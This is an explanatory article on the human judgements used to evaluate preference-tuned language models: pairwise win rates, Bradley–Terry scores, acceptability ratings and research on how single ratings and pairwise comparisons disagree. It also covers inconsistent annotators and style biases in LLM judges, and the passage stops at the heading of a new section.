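# Human judgement signals for measuring whether preference tuning has improved a language model

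## What counts as an improvement, and the human judgements used to detect it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Without further training, it makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a raw model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and other scraps of web text. Developers therefore train such models further. One stage of that training is preference tuning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that people judge to be better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each further round of tuning produces a new version of the model, called an update, and the developers must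 decide whether it is better than the previous version.

Preference tuning can improve a language model in several ways. People may prefer the updated model's answers more often, a larger share of its answers may be good enough to use, or its answers may contain fewer mistakes. Some answers may also improve so much that a few new failures hardly matter. An update can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and which improvements developers can detect depends on the kind of judgement they collect from people.

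### From human choices to a tuned model

RLHF starts from a model that developers have already trained on example questions and answers, so that it answers a prompt instead of continuing its text. This model produces two or more answers to each of many prompts, and human labellers choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer. The reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single score, which is higher for answers that labellers would be likely to choose. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates the labellers' preferences, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the tuned model close to its starting point.

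Best-of-n sampling is a way to use a reward model that takes less compute. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this leaves the language model itself unchanged. If the updated model answers with the best of 16 attempts and its predecessor with a single attempt, the comparison tests the sampling and the reward model as well as the tuning.

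Developers use human judgements both to train a model and to test the result, and the same judgement can serve either purpose. For example, ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that whether such choices are used for training or only to compare models depends on the application.

It is risky to use the same set of judgements both to train a model and to test it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes two precautions OpenAI took with InstructGPT, an early preference-tuned model. The researchers hired a separate group of labellers, who produced none of the training data, to see whether the model also pleased people whose preferences had not shaped it. They also changed the instructions. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness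 and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since those were what the researchers really cared about. A test that repeats the training question can show that training worked without showing whether it aimed at the right thing. In the extreme case, a developer grades an update with the reward model that trained it. Tuning has pushed the update towards whatever that reward model scores highly, including its mistakes, so a higher score is almost inevitable.

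### The signals

A pairwise preference is a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Some interfaces allow a tie, and others ask how strongly the labeller prefers one answer. Labellers for early versions of Anthropic's model Claude used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer was preferred.

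An absolute rating scores one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5, without comparing it to another. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, illustrates both absolute ratings and preferences. In the first example, a labeller gives 4 out of 5 to a sentence that names Paris as the capital of France and mentions the Eiffel Tower. In the second, the labeller prefers a longer answer that adds a date and the tower to the bare answer "Paris." This preference doesn't show whether anything was wrong with the bare answer, which would be fine for most people who ask the question.

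An acceptability judgement is a yes-or-no decision about whether an answer meets a stated standard, such as solving the user's problem or being good enough for a company to send to a customer unchecked. The acceptability rate is the share of answers that pass. Error labels are narrower. The labeller marks particular faults, such as a false statement, an ignored instruction or an irrelevant passage, sometimes segment by segment. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides feedback into relations among several answers and properties of a single answer, such as its acceptability or errors. Relations are easy to collect but carry little information, because they omit the strength of a preference and the reasons for it. Properties carry more information but are harder to collect.

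User feedback comes from people using the model for their own tasks. The most common form is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer, though developers can also track whether users rephrase a question, abandon a conversation or return the next day. These signals are plentiful, but users choose when to vote, and they may give a thumbs-up for a pleasant tone as readily as for a correct answer.

A reward-model score is a prediction of human judgement, and developers can compute it for millions of answers at little cost. It has the same limits as the comparisons used to train the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the rejected answers in the training data were all obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse differences in format or refusal and miss subtle differences in truthfulness.

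### Win rates and Bradley–Terry scores

The usual summary of many pairwise preferences is the win rate:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

A win rate of 50% means that neither version comes out ahead. Win rates don't show how often people saw a difference. If ties count as half a win, an update that wins 60 of 100 comparisons and loses 40 has a win rate of 60%, and so does one that wins 20 and ties 80.

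With more than two models or answers, a win rate for every pair becomes unwieldy, and researchers generally turn to the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each competitor a score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between scores. If A has the score a and B the score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 1.39 gives 80%. Training a reward model means fitting this formula. The model's scores for two answers serve as a and b, and training adjusts them until the formula assigns high probability to the choices labellers made. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, and a score of 5 or −5 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs,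 its calibration and the behaviour of the models it trains, and warns against treating its raw score as a measure of how good an answer is.

### One quality, one threshold

Most of these signals fit a simple model in which a person reading an answer perceives some degree of quality in it. When comparing two answers, the person chooses the one with the higher perceived quality, so the outcome depends on the difference between the two. When asked whether a single answer is acceptable, the person says yes if its perceived quality reaches a threshold. A rating scale has several thresholds, one for each step between ratings.

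Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give this idea a precise form borrowed from the economics of consumer choice. Their labellers may choose one of the candidate answers or an "outside option", which means rejecting them all. The value of the outside option is the threshold, and it varies with the prompt, since people tolerate small errors in a story that they would not tolerate in a factual answer. When there is only one candidate, the chance that a labeller accepts it is

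P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality − threshold))

This is the Bradley–Terry curve with the threshold standing where the rival answer stood.

The two kinds of judgement can give opposite results even when no one makes a mistake. Suppose the old version of a model answers 90 of 100 prompts acceptably. An update slightly improves 70 of those acceptable answers, makes 10 others unacceptable and leaves the remaining 20 of the 100 answers unchanged.

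| Answers | Old version | Update | Result of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Acceptable | Acceptable, slightly better | Update wins |
| 10 | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Update loses |
| 10 | Acceptable | Unchanged | Tie |
| 10 | Unacceptable | Unchanged | Tie |

The acceptability rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, so a user is now twice as likely to receive an answer that is not good enough. Yet the win rate is (70 + 10) / 100, or 80%, which most developers would take for a clear success.

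The win rate reflects the direction of each change but not its size. The acceptability rate counts only changes that cross the threshold, so it misses 70 real improvements. Average quality also depends on the size of each change. If each improvement adds 0.3 points and each breakage subtracts 3, the average falls by 0.09; if each breakage subtracts 2, the average rises by 0.01. Which of these measures should decide whether the model has improved depends on what the model is for. Ten bad answers in exchange for seventy better ones would probably be acceptable in a brainstorming tool, but they are unacceptable in a tool that advises on drug doses.

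The example also assumes that judges notice every slight improvement. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with a score lead of 0.3 wins only 57% of comparisons, so the same update, with breakages of 3, would have a win rate of about 51%. An 80% win rate built on slight improvements therefore suggests changes that have little value but are easy to notice, such as a friendlier opening or a tidier layout. The fitted score gap reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other, not how much the difference matters to them.

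### Reliability and validity

Two standards familiar from psychology, reliability and validity, apply to every signal above. Reliability is how consistently a judgement repeats when the same person, or someone else, judges the same thing again. Validity is how well the judgement measures the quality it is meant to measure.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports reliability as the rate at which labellers agreed with one another, which was 72.6% for those who produced the training data and 77.3% for the separate group. Choosing at random between two answers would produce 50% agreement. If every pair were equally hard, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time. In practice, some pairs are harder than others, and low agreement need not be the labellers' fault, because careful people will disagree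 when two answers are nearly equal in quality.

More data reduces this random kind of unreliability. In the 100-answer example, chance alone would move the win rate by about three percentage points from one sample of prompts to another, and using four times as many prompts would halve that variation. But a larger sample would not make the win rate a more valid measure of improvement. A million comparisons would estimate the 80% win rate more precisely but still not reveal the fall in acceptability.

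A shared bias is harder to spot than random error because it can raise agreement. Lambert lists several such biases in preference data, including a liking for length, certain formatting, flattery and answers that begin well. Labellers who all favoured the longer answer would agree almost perfectly, and a developer who looked only at agreement would think their labels were very good. Quality also may not be a single thing. Lambert argues that preferences drift, depend on how the question is framed and have many dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number. The quality-and-threshold model makes the same simplification, so it is best treated as an aid to reasoning about the signals rather than as a theory of how labellers think.

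### The psychological case for comparing

Most preference data consists of comparisons, and the common justification, which is much older than language models, is that people find it easier to compare things than to score them. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a labeller who may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but is still confident which of two answers is more accurate.

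In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. He began from the fact that people are inconsistent: the same observer, given the same pair on two occasions, may choose differently. Perceived excellence must therefore fluctuate, and Thurstone defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal curve. The more consistently observers choose one specimen over another, the further apart the two lie:

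S1 − S2 = x × √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

Here S1 and S2 are the positions of the specimens on the scale, σ1 and σ2 are the spreads of their fluctuations, r is the correlation between the fluctuations, and x is the proportion of choices for the first specimen, converted into standard deviations of the normal curve. If the spreads are equal, the fluctuations are uncorrelated, and 80% of choices favour the first specimen, the specimens are 1.19 spreads apart. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. This is also true of the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same structure but uses a slightly different curve.

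A positive correlation r between an observer's perceptions of two specimens favours comparing them. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both, and the effect of the mood cancels out of the difference. But Thurstone thought r was close to zero for complicated specimens such as handwriting, and there is no obvious reason why chatbot answers would be simpler. When r is zero, the difference between two perceptions has twice the variance of one perception alone, so a judge with a steady standard would do better to judge each specimen separately. The case for comparison therefore also depends on people's standards being unsteady.

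*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews the evidence for something like that premise. In the experiments it discusses, people learn a label for each item in a set, such as tones that differ only in pitch, and must then name each item when it is presented alone. For pitch, performance levels off at only about 2.3 bits, equivalent to identifying five tones without error. For the saltiness of a solution, the limit is 1.7 bits, or about three levels. Poor hearing cannot be the cause, because the same people can tell neighbouring tones apart when they hear them as a pair. Spreading the tones more widely, from a range of 420–563 Hz to one of 363–652 Hz, had almost no effect on performance. Responses also depended on the order of the items, as people placed a tone too close to the one just before it and too far from those further back.

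Stewart and colleagues explain these findings by supposing that people have no lasting memory of absolute magnitudes. They judge each tone by its difference from the last one and by what they were told the last one was. Three critics found that accuracy improves after a large jump between tones, which they said the theory could not predict without making its other predictions worse. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that with better estimates the theory does predict the improvement, although it underestimates its size. Later experiments in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* also produced evidence against the theory. But this dispute is about the mechanism, and the argument for comparisons needs only the limits and the order effects, which every theory in the field has to account for.

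Judging whether an answer is acceptable means sorting it rather than naming it, but the task seems to suffer in a similar way. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater found that the preceding item strongly influences how people classify a borderline one. A labeller's verdict on a middling answer may likewise depend on the answer before it, and thresholds can also drift over longer periods. It is uncertain how far the analogy holds, because a tone has one dimension and no content, whereas a labeller can check a date or run a piece of code, and the standard for such checks doesn't drift. Absolute judgements are probably most reliable where such checks exist and least reliable for matters like an answer's tone and style. Long answers are also hard to compare, since the labeller must decide whether better reasoning outweighs worse manners.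 Ratings and preferences collected for the same answers sometimes disagree.

### What a comparison leaves out

Even a perfectly reliable comparison does not show whether either answer is good enough. Lambert notes that the chosen answer may only be less wrong than the other, and that a model can still learn from such pairs. This is a fair reason to use comparisons for training but not for testing, because a developer deciding whether to release an update wants to know how many of its answers will let users down.

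Rho and Lee show the effect of this gap in best-of-n sampling. A reward model trained only on pairs always ranks one answer highest, even when all the candidates are bad. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as n went from 1 to 32. They then trained the reward model on data that included the outside option. This gives the scores a zero point, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. A positive score means that labellers would probably accept the answer, and a negative score means that they would probably reject it. A system can then decline to answer when no candidate scores high enough, and a customer-service chatbot, for instance, can pass the query to a human. Used in this way, the method cut false acceptances by 70%.

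The remedy brings back the kind of judgement that the psychologists found unreliable, since a labeller who rejects every candidate is applying a threshold. This is less of a problem when testing an update, because developers can give the same labellers unmarked answers from both versions in random order, so that any drift in their standards affects both versions alike. In the 100-answer example, ten answers go from acceptable to unacceptable and none go the other way. If each of those ten verdicts had been equally likely to change in either direction, all ten would go the same way about once in 500 trials.

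## The same answers rated singly and compared in pairs

If ratings and comparisons both measured quality well, the higher-rated answer would usually win a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this by collecting both for the same answers, and the two methods disagreed on about 60% of pairs. Most of that disagreement involves ties, and much of it is no worse than the disagreement among people using the same method. A smaller part seems to come from the method itself, and it may affect which of two tuned systems looks better.

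### Two groups of judges

The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. It wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions, which ranged from everyday questions to language exercises. Bansal and colleagues took 500 pairs of these answers and hired 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge them. Thirteen workers saw one answer at a time and rated it from 1 to 7. The other thirteen saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one, or "equal". Four workers judged each item. Both groups followed the same guidelines, which were to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and to use their own judgement. GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks on a larger scale, so the researchers could also compare the two methods on 42,000 pairs.

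To make the results comparable, the researchers turned ratings into preferences. The higher-rated answer in a pair counted as preferred, and equal ratings counted as a tie. When several people judged each item, the researchers averaged three ratings and rounded to a whole number. For comparisons, they took the majority choice of three people. The two methods agreed on a pair only if they produced the same winner or both produced a tie.

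Rounding makes this conversion crude. Averages of 5.33 and 4.67 both round to 5 and count as a tie, while averages of 5.67 and 5.33 round to 6 and 5 and count as a preference, although the gap is half as large. About 80% of answers also scored above 4, and people gave a large share of those a perfect 7, so the ratings could not separate many pairs.

Ties meant something different in the comparisons than in the single ratings. The form told people comparing answers to use the "equal" option sparingly. Raters got no such instruction and could not have followed it, because they saw only one answer at a time. GPT-3.5 had no "equal" option. The researchers asked it to choose twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. A tie from GPT-3.5 may therefore mean only that the position of the answers decided the outcome.

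### Many ties and some reversals

Grouping the cells of the published tables gives the following picture.

| Result for a pair of answers | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods favour the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both methods give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only the ratings give a tie | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Only the comparison gives a tie | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| The methods favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

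When people judge the answers, single ratings and pairwise comparisons agree on 40.6% of pairs. In another 45%, only one method produces a tie. Reversals, in which the lower-rated answer wins the comparison, make up 14.2%. A headline figure of 60% disagreement combines these one-sided ties with reversals, although a developer would worry far more about a reversal.

Ties also make reversals look less common than they are. Both methods produced a winner in only 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in about 34% of those, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

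It also helps to know how often the methods would agree if they had nothing to do with each other. The ratings gave a tie in 40.8% of pairs, favoured answer 1 in 29.1% and favoured answer 2 in 30.0%. For the comparisons the shares were 30.9%, 32.0% and 37.1%. Two unrelated sets of judgements with these shares would agree by luck in

0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 ≈ 0.33

of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, shows how far the observed agreement gets from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

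kappa = (0.406 − 0.330) / (1 − 0.330) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With 500 pairs, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.03, so the ratings and comparisons are related, but very weakly. GPT-3.5 does even worse, with a kappa of about 0.06. Its raw agreement of 42% is slightly higher than the human figure, but it produced so many ties that chance alone would give 38%.

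The disagreement rate depended little on which people took part. When Bansal and colleagues repeated the calculation with different sets of three annotators, the rate varied with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. GPT-4, a stronger model, gave single ratings that disagreed with its pairwise choices on 50% of a smaller sample.

### Rating two answers side by side

Bansal and colleagues also had people see both answers together but rate each one from 1 to 7. They converted these ratings into preferences and checked them against the original ratings of single answers. The results differed for 58% of 500 pairs. Both groups gave numbers here, so the disagreement can't come only from one group giving numbers while the other makes a choice.

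The researchers concluded that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. That may be right, but the experiment had no second, independent round of single-answer ratings to serve as a control. If two such rounds also disagreed on more than half of the pairs, the side-by-side display would not be needed to explain the disagreement.

Better evidence comes from another 50 pairs for which people explained their judgements. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, using the word "peeling" and two characters, each named only once. Neither answer contained a blank. People comparing the answers preferred a rambling story about two people sharing an orange by two to one. One of them wrote that it turned the task into a riddle, whereas the shorter answer was "kind of boring in comparison". People who rated the story by itself gave it 2,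 1 and 2, and listed the rules it broke. The shorter answer received 4, 4 and 5 when rated by itself.

The results reverse because the two tasks give people different grounds for judgement. A rater who sees a single answer has little to judge it against except the instruction. Someone choosing between two answers that both fail the instruction needs another reason to prefer one, such as liveliness. Neither group is exactly wrong, but a developer who wants the model to follow instructions should trust the people who rated single answers here.

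Another example is less telling. The task was to write a question about how often something happens, based on a sentence about a counter-attack by Dayak warriors in Borneo. One answer received ratings of 6, 7 and 5, and the other received 7, 6 and 7. When the answers were compared directly, two of three people preferred the lower-rated one. If one of those two had chosen the other answer, the methods would have agreed.

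The written reasons also don't establish which qualities do better under each method. Bansal and colleagues state in their abstract that people rate dense answers higher but prefer accurate ones when comparing. The opposite happened with the orange story, where the dense answer won the comparison but received the lower rating. Length doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the preferred and rejected answers in the human comparisons both averaged 49.5 words.

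The answers in the reversed pairs were closer in quality. Their ratings differed by 1.28 points on average when the two methods picked opposite winners, compared with 1.58 when the methods agreed. People who compared the answers in reversed pairs also disagreed with each other more. This fits both explanations, because when two answers are nearly equal, either a secondary quality such as liveliness or a lapse of attention can decide which one wins.

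### How much of the disagreement is noise

Different people did the rating and the comparing, so some disagreement would have appeared even if everyone had used the same method. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within a single method by checking a fourth person's choice against the majority choice of three others. They gave full credit for a match and half credit when only one of the two choices was a tie. Agreement on this scoring was 62.7%.

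The 40.6% agreement between one group's ratings and the other's comparisons gives no credit for one-sided ties, so it looks much worse than it should beside the agreement between one person's comparison and those of three colleagues, which gives half credit. With half credit for the 45.0% of cases that were one-sided ties, agreement between ratings and comparisons rises to about 63% (40.6 + 45.0 / 2), roughly the same as agreement among colleagues. Neither figure is impressive, because unrelated choices with this experiment's tie rate would score about 55%.

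The method may still make a difference. One person's choice is noisier than the majority choice of three, so two separate panels of three, both making comparisons, would probably have agreed more than 62.7% of the time. The effect of the method would be the gap between that unknown figure and 63%. But that gap cannot account for most of the 60% disagreement, and the result is weak evidence that people hold different opinions when they rate than when they compare.

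Ties also account for much of the disagreement when every annotator compares answers in pairs. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator called a tie while the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The equivalent kappa between ratings and comparisons in the Alpaca data, counting only pairs on which both methods picked a winner, is about 0.32. The gap may reflect a real difference between rating and comparing, but the answers, annotators and instructions also differed, and the 0.68 excludes a sixth annotator who agreed less with the rest.

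People also use the same rating scale differently, which adds noise that comparisons avoid. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tests both methods on expert judgements of aesthetics. Each expert's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of an expert's scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts' rankings were closer to the group's consensus when they compared items than when they rated them. In the Alpaca experiment, the two answers in a pair were separate rating tasks, so a lenient person may have rated one answer and a strict person the other.

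### Asking the same person again

The cleanest way to measure noise is to give the same person the same task twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, in which ten people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal details about them and the other without. Three days later they judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance. Overall, about a third of preferences were not repeated three days later, even though nobody was better placed than the participants to know what they wanted.

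In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that such instability may sometimes arise because there is no preference to measure, and not only from noise around a real one. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from research on public opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. They had no settled opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from "constructed preferences", which people assemble on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference partly reflects what the person values, but a different wording or setting may bring other considerations to mind and change the answer.

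The distinction affects how a developer should handle disagreement. Averaging over more people works if each has a preference and reports it with some random error. It also works, up to a point, if people construct their preferences from sensible but varying considerations. But if they have no preference, the average may reflect little more than the layout of the form.

In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a scale up to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 cases, out of 683 candidates, in which the same person had scored answers to near-identical prompts at least 15 points apart. The answers were also identical in only 65 of these cases, and a different answer may well deserve a different score. Of those 65 cases, 44 were exact repeats, in which the model was also the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three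 occasions.

The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One of the 14 was a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored at 87 and 54. The answer could be read as balanced or evasive. The researchers based these classifications on their own reading of the content, and they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the figures don't show how often people contradict themselves. The greeting does suggest that a 100-point scale can require people to make distinctions they don't have in mind. Someone who gave it 10, 50 and 100 might have said each time that it was an acceptable reply to "Hello". For such material, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking people only whether a response is acceptable or unacceptable.

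Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On average, though, people rated the first reactor request 15 points more harmful than the second, so they may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

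Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether unstable judgements change collective verdicts. For each annotator, they compared the spread of ratings within one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the spread across random sets of that person's ratings, and treated a relatively wide spread within themes as inconsistency. Removing the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half also rated harm about 13 points higher on average, so the removed annotators had lowered the ratings overall, not just added random error.

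Their measure of inconsistency is open to question because requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who separates mild requests from serious ones will have a wider spread of ratings than one who rates everything on the theme near 100, and so will look less consistent. The simulation also used panels of only five people, so removing half of the annotators at random would presumably flip some borderline verdicts too. The 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators can alter what counts as harmful, but not that the remaining annotators were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

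### Reversals with a predictable direction

Random error makes two methods disagree in no particular direction. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that changing the question can also push judgements in a direction they can predict. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
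- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students looked at six such pairs and chose the bet they would rather play in each. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

After choosing the safer bet, students asked a higher price for the riskier one 83% of the time, but after choosing the riskier bet, they asked more for the safer one only 6% of the time. They reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later priced the bets in the opposite order, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

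Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether unreliable answers alone could explain this. They supposed that each person had one true preference and sometimes misreported it, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. If p is the chance that someone truly prefers the safer bet, the frequencies of the four combinations of choice and price determine p × (1 − p). That product cannot exceed 0.25, but the data from all three of their experiments required a larger value, so no rate of random error could fit the results.

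Their explanation is that the two tasks direct attention to different features. A person setting a price starts from the amount to be won, which is already in dollars, and lowers it too little to allow for the chance of losing. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. Predictable reversals were less frequent when people named buying prices, which are usually lower than selling prices, but they persisted when 14 students played with real money after careful instruction. The experimenter then pressed 11 of the students to resolve the contradiction, and two refused to change anything. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same effect among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

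The students in these experiments named prices for the bets, though Ghafouri and colleagues describe the effect as choosing one option but rating the other higher. In earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mainly on its probabilities, as choices do, while prices depend on the payoffs. The experiments therefore don't predict that a 1-to-7 rating of a chatbot's answer will contradict a choice between answers. They support the more general point that the way people are asked can give extra weight to one feature, as the instruction's rules seem to have mattered more to people who saw the orange story alone.

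Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments also suggest a better way to analyse the Alpaca data. "Answer 1" and "answer 2" are arbitrary labels, so we can't learn anything from reversals being about equally common in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic could detect a bias because they knew which bet had the better odds and which had the larger prize. A similar test would use pairs in which one answer follows the instruction more closely and the other is livelier, then count how often the livelier answer is preferred in the comparison but rated lower on its own, and how often the opposite happens.

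### Which system comes out ahead

Disagreements over individual answers might cancel out over hundreds of prompts, so Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the choice of method changes the result for a whole system. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. They then measured win rates against DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, on 553 new prompts. People judged the answers both by comparing them in pairs and by rating them singly, with the higher rating counting as a win.

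In human comparisons, ordinary Alpaca had a win rate of 33.9%. The win rate rose to 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and to 45.1% with the one trained on preferences. The table gives the gains over ordinary Alpaca in percentage points.

| Reward model trained on | Gain under human comparisons | Gain under human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

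Bansal and colleagues say that each method of evaluation favours the system trained with the same method, and they call this "evaluation inconsistency". The right-hand column gives that claim very little support. With 553 prompts, the standard error is roughly 2 percentage points for a win rate and 2.5 to 3 for the difference between two win rates. The rating-trained system's lead of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. The preference-trained system's lead of 5.9 points under human comparisons is about two standard errors, so it is probably real but not certain.

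The claim of inconsistency depends on the change between columns, from a lead of 5.9 points to a deficit of 0.7. That 6.6-point swing has a standard error of about 3.5 to 4, which puts it a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. These estimates treat the results as independent, but both systems answered the same prompts, so the true error may be somewhat smaller. Still, a fair reading is that comparisons showed a clear benefit from preference-trained selection, while ratings could barely show that either system had improved on ordinary Alpaca. That difference would matter to a developer even without a reversal.

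The pattern was stronger when GPT-3.5 was the judge. In a version of the experiment with a different kind of reward model, GPT-3.5 favoured the rating-trained system by 5.7 points when it rated answers and the preference-trained system by 3.4 points when it compared them. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels for both reward models, so each system had an advantage when tested with the kind of judgement it was trained on. The crossover is weakest in the human evaluation, which doesn't have this problem. The training sets also differed in size. HelpSteer2, a later dataset, has both kinds of judgement for the same answers, so it allows a fairer comparison of reward models.

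Bansal and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca on the answers that each reward model selected, which is closer to a real update than best-of-64 selection. The preference-trained version scored 1.3 points higher in GPT-3.5's comparisons, and the rating-trained version scored 1.0 point higher in its ratings. Both gaps are well within sampling error.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge, and whether it scores answers separately or compares them in pairs can then have a larger and more predictable effect. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open models as judges, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They recorded which of two chatbot answers each judge favoured, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without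 changing its facts. The rewritten answer overtook its rival in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two, and in about 9% when they scored them separately.

Some of those flips may have been reasonable, because the questions were open-ended and a more polite or expert tone can improve an answer. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test with an objective standard. They wrote 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only those rules. When both answers followed every rule and differed only in style, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases when rating them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them, although ties were allowed. The judges could usually identify an answer that broke a rule. Rewriting that answer in an assertive tone made them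 much worse at this when they compared answers, but hardly affected them when they scored each one separately.

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that separate scoring is more reliable for tasks like following instructions. Win rates from an LLM judge may therefore mislead if tuning has taught the updated model to sound confident, but separate scores that seldom change may also miss real improvements. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used a stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, on 7,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. When the judge scored answers separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of pairs tied, because it used only about 20 different scores. In direct comparisons, only 3.9% tied. When separate scores tied but a reference score supplied with the data favoured one answer, direct comparison picked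 that answer 78.5% of the time.

The two results are compatible because comparing answers makes a judge more sensitive to small differences, which can help or hurt depending on what the differences are. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs that differed only in irrelevant style, so nearly every verdict except a tie was an error. Landesberg's pairs often differed in quality, so a tie usually lost information. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gives a reason for caution with the closest pairs. Two smaller OpenAI models gave the answers in its pairs nearly the same scores on average. They still picked winners when comparing the answers, but often picked a different one when the researchers repeated the question.

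When an update changes most answers only slightly, scoring them separately will tend to produce ties, while comparing them in pairs will produce wins and losses. Landesberg found that GPT-5's comparisons were right 94.1% of the time when the reference scores were far apart but only 66.3% when they were close. A developer can repeat the comparisons to see which verdicts are stable, but detecting a judge's consistent preference for confident prose requires a check that does not depend on the judge's taste, such as the formatting rules in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment.

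## Five evaluation methods applied to the same four chatbots

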